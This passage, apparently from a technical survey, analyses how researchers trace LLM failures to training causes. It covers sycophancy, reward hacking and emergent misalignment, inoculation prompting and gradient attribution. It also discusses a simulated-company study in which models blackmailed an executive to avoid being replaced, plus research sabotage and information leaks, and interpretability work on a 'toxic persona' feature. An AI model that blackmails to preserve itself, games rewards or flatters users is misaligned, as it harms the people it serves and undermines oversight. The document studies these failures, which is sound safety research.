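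OpenAI's evidence is weaker here than in the goblin case. Restoring the previous model showed that something in the update was responsible, but the update contained many changes. The company doesn't report an uplift for each reward or any training runs that left out individual changes. It also changed the system prompt the night before it began the full rollback, so any improvement users saw may not have come entirely from the older weights.

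Before the launch, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. That was poor evidence against sycophancy, because OpenAI's user tests rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. If users rate flattery highly during training, they are likely to do so in the test too. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its launch process and went ahead.

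### Reward hacking and broader misalignment

A reward can also cause failures it never scored. A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, may start to give harmful advice or endorse extreme views on unrelated topics. This is called emergent misalignment. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether reward hacking in production training has the same effect.

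*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises that study as finding that models that had learned to hack their rewards became misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. Inoculation prompting reduced the misalignment by 75 to 90%. This method changes the training prompts to permit or request the unwanted behaviour, and leaves that instruction out during testing.

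The success of inoculation suggests that rewarding the cheating is only part of the cause. If learning to cheat were enough to make a model broadly misaligned, allowing the cheating in the prompt should make no difference. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches models to associate cheating with general misalignment, and that the changed prompt interrupts this association.

Fine-tuning experiments support this distinction between the narrow behaviour and its wider effects. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and unusual tastes in art and music. Each produced emergent misalignment, while similar datasets without the odd behaviour did not. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the misalignment, but the models still learned the narrow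 behaviour and showed it without the prompt.

In a simpler experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model answered in English at test time but still often used capitals. The content of the instruction matters. In the insecure-code experiment, a prompt that described subtle errors in the code reduced misalignment, but a similarly worded placebo that did not mention errors did not.

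Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate study with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method in four settings where the fine-tuning data taught both a useful skill and a bad habit. In one, they trained a model on programs that cheat on tests and added an instruction to cheat. When prompted without that instruction after training, the model wrote correct solutions. They found that prompts that made the original model misbehave more also tended to work better as inoculation.

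Their explanation is that training changes the model little if the prompt already produces the behaviour. In a model that chooses between cheating and not cheating, one step of fine-tuning on a cheating example raises the logit for cheating in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the current probability of cheating. This factor is 0.98 if the model normally cheats 2% of the time, and falls to 0.05 if an instruction raises that rate to 95%. GRPO would behave similarly in the extreme case where every response in a group cheats and earns the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero and the group's rewards don't change the model.

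Inoculation has limits as a diagnostic. The investigator has to know which behaviour to name, and Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The failure may also remain in the model without showing up in ordinary tests. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of responses to prompts in the format of those examples. The inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", reduced the rate to 1% or less in seven of ten models. But when the test included that prompt, the rate was nearly 100% for the models in which inoculation had otherwise worked. Even a prompt telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters could bring back the Hitler persona.

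These results come from supervised fine-tuning, and conditions closer to reinforcement learning reduced the problem. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions. The inoculation prompt then triggered broader misalignment in 21.6% of responses when the model had trained on another model's answers, and in 11.6% when it had trained on its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including the written reasoning in the training examples lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. These experiments don't show how much hidden misalignment remains after inoculation in production training. An investigator who uses inoculation to test a suspected cause should therefore also test the model with prompts that resemble the training prompts.

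### Tracing a behaviour to individual rollouts

An audit can identify a biased reward, but not which rollouts taught the model the behaviour. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests whether gradient-based attribution can identify those rollouts, using BehaviorTrace, a set of experiments in which the cause is known. The model tested has only 1.5 billion weights, so the results may not apply to larger systems.

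Nautiyal planted a meaningless association in the model between "frobnitz" in the prompt and "QZXBT" in the response. A short round of SFT on ten examples introduced the association, and GRPO then reinforced it. During the first 200 of 1,000 GRPO steps, a random half of the rollouts were eligible for a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". Three runs with identical settings but different seeds produced the behaviour in 100%, 40% and 70% of test responses.

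To check that the boosted rollouts matter, Nautiyal used retraining results from an earlier, closely matched setup in which the bonus applied throughout training. Removing the boosted rollouts lowered the rate of the behaviour by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on the three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts, chosen at random, had no effect on any seed. With 20 test prompts per seed, the smallest drop is only three responses, but the rate fell on all three seeds. On the first seed, the behaviour still appeared in about 65% of responses without the boosted rollouts, because SFT had already taught it.

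Attribution methods were then tested on finding the boosted rollouts from their gradients. The table compares a version of TracIn that uses only the gradient's direction with a control that uses only its size and no information about the behaviour.

| Measure | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of selected rollouts that were boosted: direction | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| The same: size only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
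| The same: chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Ranking responses after correcting for fluency: direction | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| The same: size only | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |
| Similarity of trigger-token gradient to a target from real responses | 0.230 | 0.114 | 0.295 |
| The same, with an artificial target | −0.027 | 0.002 | −0.111 |

The directional method selected boosted rollouts more than four times as often as chance, but gradient size alone did about as well. In GRPO, a group whose responses all have the same reward contributes no gradient. The planted bonus creates differences in reward, so large gradients mark the steps in which the model was learning at all. Among the early steps that did change the model, every method performed about as well as chance, because the rollouts in a step shared a single gradient.

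Nautiyal next computed a separate gradient for each response, using new responses because the training logs did not include the original text. The ranking score in the table is the probability that a method ranks a response with the behaviour above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. Here the confound was fluency, the probability the model assigns to its own text. By this point, 82 to 93% of responses contained "QZXBT", so a response without it was unusual for the model. Ranking responses by fluency alone worked at least as well as any gradient method on the same sample.

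The results were unstable after a correction for fluency. Direction was no better than chance on seed 0, and size was no better than chance on seed 1. With a fresh sample of responses from the same seed-1 model, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance. Nautiyal had decided in advance that direction would have to clearly beat both chance and gradient size, and it didn't on any seed. A developer who ran such an analysis only once could easily blame the wrong rollouts.

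The gradient of the trigger token alone did give a consistent signal on all three seeds. It pointed in a similar direction to a target that Nautiyal built from occurrences of the token in real responses. An artificial target, with the token placed at the start of a reply, did not work. The effect of a few tokens may get lost in the gradient of a whole response, so scoring short passages could be more promising than scoring rollouts.

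This is only a lead, because the experiment involved a single unusual token, and a text search would have found the relevant rollouts almost perfectly, as it would for goblins. Attribution would be more useful for a failure such as sycophancy, which no particular word identifies, but Nautiyal has not tested whether the token-level signal is still present in such cases.

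## Could the cause be something the training lacked?

Researchers use training-data attribution and reward audits to look for something in the training that pushed a model towards its failure. But a model can also fail because its training never covered the situation. For example, Tülu 3 tended to deny true claims about inventions partly because its training included too few questions that named the right inventor.

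Attribution can't find a missing example, because it ranks the examples in the dataset. The influence function can estimate what adding an example would do, but somebody has to write the example first, and there is no limit to the texts a dataset lacks. The investigator therefore has to guess what is missing, add it and train again. For added material $A$, the reduction in the failure rate is

$$\alpha_B(A) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[B(\theta_{D,\xi}) - B(\theta_{D\cup A,\xi})\big].$$

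Training a model on hundreds of correct responses to the prompts that trigger a failure will usually make the failure rarer, whatever caused it, so even a large reduction doesn't show that the original training lacked something. Testing the model in situations unlike the added material is more informative. If its behaviour improves there too, the original training probably lacked something more general than the right answers to a few prompts.

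### Blackmail in a simulated company

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a simulated company. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that read the company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main version, Alex's instructions were to serve American interests. Alex then read emails showing that the company was moving away from that goal, that an executive named Kyle was about to replace Alex with a system that shared the company's new direction, and that Kyle was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Anthropic uses the term agentic misalignment for cases like this, where a model working as an agent independently and intentionally chooses a harmful action.

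The researchers had written the emails so that only blackmail seemed likely to work. When they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model misbehaved. The 96% blackmail rate comes from one contrived scenario, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

### The case for a gap in safety training

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic looked for the cause. They started with three hypotheses:

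1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged the behaviour.
2. The behaviour was a bad generalisation from other training, such as training for capabilities.
3. The safety training had a gap, so Claude had not learned how to act in such situations and fell back on its pretraining prior.

Anthropic now considers the third explanation "largely responsible". When it trained Claude 4, nearly all the safety data consisted of ordinary chats with no agentic tool use. Such data had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with. The gap is consistent with the failure, but that doesn't show that it caused the failure.

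To test whether broader safety training would help, the researchers trained an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 by reinforcement learning on chats that mostly contained harmful requests. In some of these chats, they added tool definitions and more varied system prompts but left the user's request unchanged. The tools were of no use for the request, yet the model improved faster on simulated tests of agentic misalignment than it did with the plain chats alone. The gain was small but significant, and because the tools and system prompts changed together, either could have produced it.

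Another experiment varied the name of the AI in a scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name, although it still misbehaved fairly often. Kutasov and colleagues think that the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acts as it expects an AI character to act, and that the name Claude leads it to play the character shaped by safety training. This suggests that the effects of safety training depend partly on the model playing that character, but it doesn't show what the model draws on when the character has another name.

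The researchers also tried to change the prior directly. They took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. The stories were not specifically about blackmail. After SFT on generic chats, this model misbehaved significantly less in the simulations than a model that had not been trained on the stories.

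That comparison leaves open whether any polished text would have helped. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested this on small open models in *Constitutional adapters*. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 advice dialogues and stories based on the constitution, and a similar control set based on a handbook about careful work that contained nothing about values. Small add-on modules trained on the constitution set almost eliminated leaks of embarrassing information in agentic tests. Modules trained on the handbook set made the models easier to talk into harmful answers, so at least for that failure, the benefit doesn't come from the format or the extra training.

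### Which hypotheses remain

In Anthropic's experiments, a checkpoint that had been through pretraining and SFT, but no reinforcement learning of its own, committed blackmail in over 60% of runs. The reward therefore wasn't needed to produce the behaviour, which counts against a faulty reward as the main cause. A small doubt remains because the SFT transcripts came from a production reinforcement-learning run, and the checkpoint could have picked up habits from them.

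Kutasov and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller, Haiku-class model. The baseline had only generic SFT. The other three had first trained on documents about the constitution, and two of those also had higher-quality SFT data. The versions that started out better stayed ahead, but even the baseline improved. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public account of the same research, a scaled-down run of the post-training pipeline lowered the failure rate only slightly before the rate levelled off.

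Kutasov and colleagues conclude that neither of the first two hypotheses explains the blackmail. Their evidence against the first is much stronger than their evidence against the second. If the safety rewards had encouraged blackmail, more training on them should have made it more common. But the four-way experiment used only environments that target harmlessness, and the scaled-down run also focused on alignment data. Neither can rule out that reinforcement learning for capabilities, such as coding, made blackmail more likely in the full Claude 4 models.

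Results from other models give us some reason to keep that possibility open. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic examples of tool use and found that it leaked confidential information more often afterwards. Filtering harmful actions out of the examples made no meaningful difference. Blackmail stayed below 3%, however, so the experiment did not reproduce Claude's failure. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' reward-hacking experiments, too, rewarded cheating produced the agentic misalignment that survived chat-based safety training. A gap in safety training can explain why misaligned behavior persisted, but its origin may still need a separate explanation.

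### Right actions and good reasons

Anthropic first tried to fix the problem by training on scenarios much like the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of situations in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it by unethical means. The researchers sampled responses from the model, kept those in which it behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. In a second version, they added an instruction to the system prompt when sampling, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to avoid deception, and removed it before training. These responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation.

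The researchers also built "difficult advice" dialogues, in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only advises. One user, a security architect for a power grid, asks whether to let automated defences act more widely without human approval. The table gives the average failure rate over simulations of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Failure rate |
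|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in scenarios close to the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The last figure follows from the researchers' statement that one step in preparing the advice data made a 19-fold difference. Without that step, the rate was 19%. Their claim that the advice data was 28 times as efficient fits a comparison with the 85-million-token set. But the advice data needed about a tenth as many tokens as the set that reached 3%.

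Why did thousands of correct demonstrations achieve so little? Part of the answer may be that a model learns little from its own responses. Let $G$ be the set of good responses to a prompt, and $q$ the probability that the model gives one of them. Averaged over the model's own good responses, the gradient at the start of training is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,y\in G\big] = \nabla\log q = (1-q)\,\nabla\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

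Everything else about the responses averages out, so training only increases $q$. As in inoculation prompting, the effect shrinks as $q$ approaches one. Responses sampled under an extra instruction differ from what the model would normally write, so the model can also learn from the style of argument in them.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. The comparison supports this, and repeating some of it with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset gave similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. But the responses with more reasoning were also less like the model's usual output. Training on equally unfamiliar responses that contain no ethical discussion could separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the unfamiliarity.

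To produce the advice data, Claude drafted and revised the users' prompts, answered them under an instruction to follow the constitution, and then rewrote each answer with the relevant section of the constitution in view. Leaving out the revision of the prompts raised the failure rate to 2%, an increase within the margin of error. Leaving out the final rewrite raised it to 19%, close to the untreated model's 22%. Dialogues about ethical dilemmas alone were therefore not enough, and most of the benefit depended on what the answers said. Since the rewrite could change an answer's advice, reasons and general quality all at once, the ablation doesn't show which of these Claude had lacked.

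### A better score on the test

Training on scenarios close to the tests made blackmail rarer but did not improve the model's results on a separate automated alignment assessment. Training on the 3 million tokens of advice did improve those results, and the model trained this way had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour among those compared.

Several rules would produce good behaviour in the training scenarios. A model could learn never to harm people for the sake of its goal, or only to be careful when its inbox contains a shutdown notice and a compromising secret. With either rule, it would pass a test built from similar scenarios. Suppose a model fails in 20% of all situations, and training lowers this to 1% in the 1% of situations that resemble the test and to 18% elsewhere. The test would show a drop from 20% to 1%, but the overall rate would fall only to 17.8%. The developer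 could also no longer use the test to judge how the model behaves elsewhere.

Something like this seems to have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on the synthetic scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the scenarios. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

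According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment test. Haiku 4.5 was the other released model that trained on scenarios like those in the test, so its score is poor evidence of a general cure. Models pretrained after Anthropic published the scenario might also recognise it, and in the original study Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test. This problem doesn't affect the versions of Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 used in the experiments, which Anthropic pretrained before publication. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran new simulations on frontier models from six developers, including its own, and again described agentic failures.

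### Did stories about evil AI cause the blackmail?

In a larger experiment, training base models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 19% can't be compared with the figures for advice data, which come from a different starting model and are averages of three tests. More text helped, up to 350 million tokens. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories showed an AI calmly handling ordinary but difficult conversations, and the researchers don't know whether that mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would work.

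Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AI behaviour from science fiction. Anthropic was bolder in a post on X, saying it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". News coverage often dropped the remaining caution. The headline of Leistner (2026), *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, presents the cause as Anthropic's settled finding. In *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), The Next Web wrote that the company had "traced" the behaviour to science fiction, but also called the explanation plausible and doubted that it was complete. It credited the perfect scores since Haiku 4.5 to the new training stories, without mentioning that Haiku 4.5 had trained on scenarios close to the test.

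The experiments measure the effect of adding good stories, so they don't prove that evil-AI stories were the cause. Testing that would require pretraining a model without the evil-AI stories, and Anthropic reports no such run. In the original study, GPT-4o blackmailed Kyle in 15% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%, though both were presumably trained on plenty of science fiction. Something besides the stories must explain the difference, perhaps post-training or the ability to recognize that the emails could be used for blackmail.

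*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a forum post, disputes the inference and offers two other explanations that fit the data. (Hyperstition here is the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it about.) Claude may have imitated the many stories in which humans blackmail each other, because the scenario included details that only make sense if somebody uses them. Or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power. Training on many good stories could have overwhelmed either tendency. A commenter replied that the results do make pretraining a likely factor, and that a fix may work without being aimed at the cause. Both of the commenter's points seem right, but they support a role for pretraining in general, which is a weaker claim than the one about evil AIs.

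In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of experiment that is missing for Claude, using models with 6.9 billion weights. They pretrained one model on ordinary web text and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. They trained two more on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents describing either misaligned or well-behaved AIs. They then gave each model questions with one aligned and one misaligned option.

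| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, topics covered by the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the AI discussion helped, which is direct evidence that such text can make a model choose worse. But the filter also removed neutral writing about AI, so the result doesn't show that evil characters were the cause. On the covered topics, adding good examples lowered the rate by 36 points, while filtering lowered it by only 14, so the improvement from good stories is a poor measure of how much harm the existing text did. After SFT and DPO, the model trained on extra text about misaligned AIs did better than the model trained on ordinary text. Each condition had only one training run. The test was also very different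 from running a company's inbox, because the model chose between two options and random choices would give a rate of 50%.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used the same synthetic documents on a larger model, similar in size to o4-mini. One version trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, one on the same amount about misaligned AIs, and one on neither. All three then had reasoning training but no safety training. On a variant of the blackmail test, the version trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did best, but the version trained on documents about misaligned AIs also did better than the one with no extra documents. On agentic tests, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

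This result also limits what Anthropic's story experiment can show, because its baseline received no extra documents either. If even stories about misbehaving AIs can reduce blackmail, an improvement after stories about well-behaved AIs doesn't show that the model had lacked good examples, let alone that it had read too many bad ones. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make alignment more salient to the model. OpenAI's negative result on agentic tests doesn't refute Anthropic's gains, because the two experiments used different documents, models and later training.

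Improvements can also come from other stages of training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reduced agentic misalignment by training models on documents that explain their intended behaviour, after pretraining and before alignment fine-tuning. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found that the gains spread beyond the training domains. We therefore can't infer the stage at which a problem arose from the stage at which a remedy works.

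An experiment cheaper than a new pretraining run could narrow down the cause for Claude. Anthropic could train copies of one base model on equal amounts of fiction, giving each copy stories about good AIs, bad AIs, honest human employees or none of these. If stories about honest employees worked as well as stories about good AIs, the model's expectations about AI in particular would look much less important.

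## What inside the model produces the failure?

Anthropic's explanation of Claude's blackmail relies on the idea that the model plays a character. Outputs alone can't show whether a network represents anything like a character, so researchers look for the mechanism in its activations and change those activations to see whether the behaviour changes.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another to find out which of them matter. Causal tracing, the recipe in the earlier example of Virginia State Route 33, is a common version. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, divide it into three kinds of run:

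1. In the clean run, the network reads an ordinary prompt. The researchers store its activations and the probability $P$ of the right answer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add noise to the embeddings of the prompt, and the probability falls to $P^*$.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the clean activation of one component $c$. The probability becomes $P^*_c$.

The share of the lost probability that the component recovers is

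$$R_c = \frac{P^*_c - P^*}{P - P^*}.$$

If the probability is 0.8 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.45 after restoring one MLP, that MLP recovers half of the drop. The researchers repeat the restored run for every component and token position. For a 32-layer network and a ten-token prompt, testing attention and the MLP separately takes 640 restored runs. The recovered shares don't have to add up to one, because two components that pass along the same information, one after the other, may each recover nearly all of the drop.

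The noise may put the network into states that no real text produces, so a failure can instead be studied with a minimal pair, two nearly identical prompts of which only one triggers the failure. Copying an activation from the run on the failing prompt into the run on the normal prompt tests whether the failure appears there, and copying in the other direction tests whether it disappears. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that their positions correspond.

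### Removing a direction

An activation contains much besides the failure, so researchers often change only one direction within it. As in the attribution study of OLMo 2, they take a difference of average activations, here between cases with and without the failure, and scale it to length one. To remove this direction $u$ from the residual stream, they subtract the part of $h$ that lies along it. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, write the operation with an adjustable strength $s$:

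$$h' = h - s\,(h\cdot u)\,u.$$

With $s=1$, $h'$ has no component along $u$. For example, if $h=(2,\,1)$ and $u=(0.6,\,0.8)$, then $h\cdot u=2$ and $h'=(0.8,\,-0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $u$. Later layers could add a component along $u$ back, so researchers often repeat the projection at every layer.

Steering instead adds a fixed amount, $h'=h+\alpha u$, regardless of how much of $u$ the activation already contains. A negative $\alpha$ can therefore push the activation's component along $u$ past zero, which a projection with $s=1$ never does.

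These interventions test whether a mechanism is necessary, meaning that removing it stops the failure, and whether it is sufficient, meaning that inserting it into a model that doesn't fail produces the failure. Suppose a fine-tuned model fails on 40% of prompts, the original model never fails, and fine-tuning strengthened two directions, A and B. The table shows what happens to the failure rate in three possible cases.

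| How the failure works | Remove A from the fine-tuned model | Insert A into the original model |
|---|---|---|
| A alone causes it | 40% → 0% | 0% → 40% |
| It needs both A and B | 40% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Either A or B is enough | 40% → 40% | 0% → 40% |

An investigator needs both tests, because removing A would not reveal its role in the third case and inserting it would not reveal its role in the second. The strength of the insertion also matters. If fine-tuning moved the activations by 2 units along A, but the failure appears only when the investigator adds 10, the insertion provides little evidence about what fine-tuning did.

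### Sparse autoencoders

To compute a difference of averages, the investigator must already know which cases to compare, and the resulting direction may mix several concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits activations into many features without being told what to look for. It resembles the crosscoder used in model diffing, but it learns from one model's activations. A common version computes

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W(h-b)\big), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_j f_j v_j,$$

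where TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and the directions $v_j$ to make $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Because only a few features can be active at once, many of them come to respond to something a person can recognise, such as sarcasm or legal language.

Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, so the name is an interpretation. The features also miss whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. But each feature has a direction $v_j$ that researchers can use for steering, to test whether the feature affects behaviour.

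### The persona behind emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment needs an internal explanation because the behaviour spreads far beyond the training data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model then gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a broader set of 48. Most of the misalignment disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain it.

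Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions for each subject and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Only the incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Both versions used the same questions, so this is good evidence that the incorrect answers caused the misalignment, but it doesn't explain why training on car advice would affect what a model says about robbing banks.

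Wang and colleagues compared activations before and after fine-tuning. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, allowing 64 active features per token. They chose the base model because they expected the relevant features to form during pretraining. Then they ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts, ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased, and kept the top 1,000.

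The researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features to see which ones affect its behaviour. They adjusted the strength to keep incoherent responses at or below 10%, and selected the ten features that produced the most misalignment. Steering the misaligned models away from these features reduced their misalignment. This second test matters because a feature's ability to cause misalignment in the original model doesn't confirm that the fine-tuned models use it.

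The strongest feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, including a Nazi war criminal and a villain in fan fiction. It also responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) that ask the model to adopt a persona. The researchers call this feature the "toxic persona". Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

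Steering the model towards the toxic persona made it recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, whereas steering it towards one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to involve several mechanisms, which different datasets activate to different degrees. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate the sarcasm features, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement.

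The evidence that the toxic persona is sufficient for misalignment is stronger than the evidence that it is necessary. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter account of the same research, reports that steering away from the persona almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information. It also calls steering a "blunt instrument", because steering strong enough to produce misalignment sometimes makes responses incoherent or cuts them short.

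Ustaomeroglu and Qu also use this two-sided test in *BLOCK-EM* (2026), checking whether each candidate feature can induce misalignment in the original model and repair it in the misaligned one. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies similar steering to open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to help trace the behaviour to training data.

Nadaf looked for the mechanism before any fine-tuning. In the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, he compared activations on identical responses after prompts that described the same speaker as either reckless or cautious. The differences defined a small set of directions, a subspace, that was largely shared across four subjects. Adding these directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while a random vector of the same size had no such effect. This supports the idea that fine-tuning strengthens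 a persona the model already has.

### How training could strengthen a persona

Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning amplifies a misaligned persona because that makes the incorrect training answers more likely. A toy model shows how this could work. Suppose the network behaves like a mixture of a bad character, with weight $\pi$, and a helpful assistant. They give a training answer $y$ the probabilities $a$ and $b$:

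$$p(y) = \pi a + (1-\pi)b.$$

A training step on $y$ raises the bad character's logit, $\lambda=\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial\lambda} = \frac{\pi a}{p(y)} - \pi.$$

By Bayes' rule, the first term on the right is the probability that the bad character wrote the answer, given the answer, and the second is the character's prior probability. Training therefore strengthens the character to the extent that the answer is evidence for it. With $\pi=0.01$, $a=0.5$ and $b=0.05$, seeing the answer raises the probability of the bad character from 1% to about 9%. If the prompt requests insecure code for a security course, a helpful assistant would write it too, and if that makes $a=b$, the two terms cancel and training doesn't strengthen the character.

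This fits Betley and colleagues' control experiment, though real networks may not contain such a clean mixture. Reinforcement learning results also fit. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers, it too became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number and doesn't describe a villain, so the model probably had the persona before this training. Some of the model's written reasoning referred to a "bad boy" persona.

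The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the answers in the fine-tuning data were incorrect, whereas misalignment first showed up in the tests at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Developers could therefore use the feature to detect bad data before the model visibly misbehaves. But a threshold this low would also flag models that never go on to fail the tests.

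The researchers already knew what behaviour they were looking for, and a brief fine-tuning had left most of the model unchanged. Finding an unknown failure after months of varied post-training would be harder. As a partial check, they repeated the first step of the search using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that reveal misalignment. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features still ranked among the 100 largest increases, but someone who didn't know about the misalignment would still have had to recognise that these features mattered.

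### Controls for an ablation

Good controls matter more when the effect is small. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied a form of sycophancy in which a model answers correctly but switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. They tested eight Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights on 568 trivia questions, using several kinds of objection.

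For each model, the researchers computed a "capitulation direction" from the difference in activations between cases where it gave in and cases where it held firm on the same question. They then tested how well the direction distinguished the two outcomes on questions left out of the calculation. Chance was 0.5, and they had set a passing score of 0.70 in advance. All five models below 7 billion weights failed, and the three larger ones passed. The same procedure perfectly separated conversations with an objection from those without one in all eight models, so a broken pipeline can't explain the failed tests.

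Aamir and Bin Adil removed the direction from three of the models. The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer before the ablation and how much the ablation changed that rate.

| Model | Score of the direction | Rate before | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
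| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 (rejected) | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |

In Qwen2.5 7B, the rate fell to 13.0%, so most of the behaviour remained. The interval for Llama excludes an improvement as large as Qwen's, even though Llama's direction had passed the test. Being able to read a behaviour from a direction doesn't guarantee that the model uses that direction to produce it.

Three controls make the Qwen result more credible. For one of them, Aamir and Bin Adil generated both arms of each comparison with the same software and switched on the ablation in only one arm. The software supports hooks, pieces of code that researchers use to intercept and change activations while the network runs. The software itself also changed the output. Llama 3.1 8B got stuck repeating itself in 13% of cases with this software, against less than 1% with the usual software running the same weights. Comparing an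 ablated model in one program with an ordinary model in the other would have mixed the effect of the ablation with the effect of the software.

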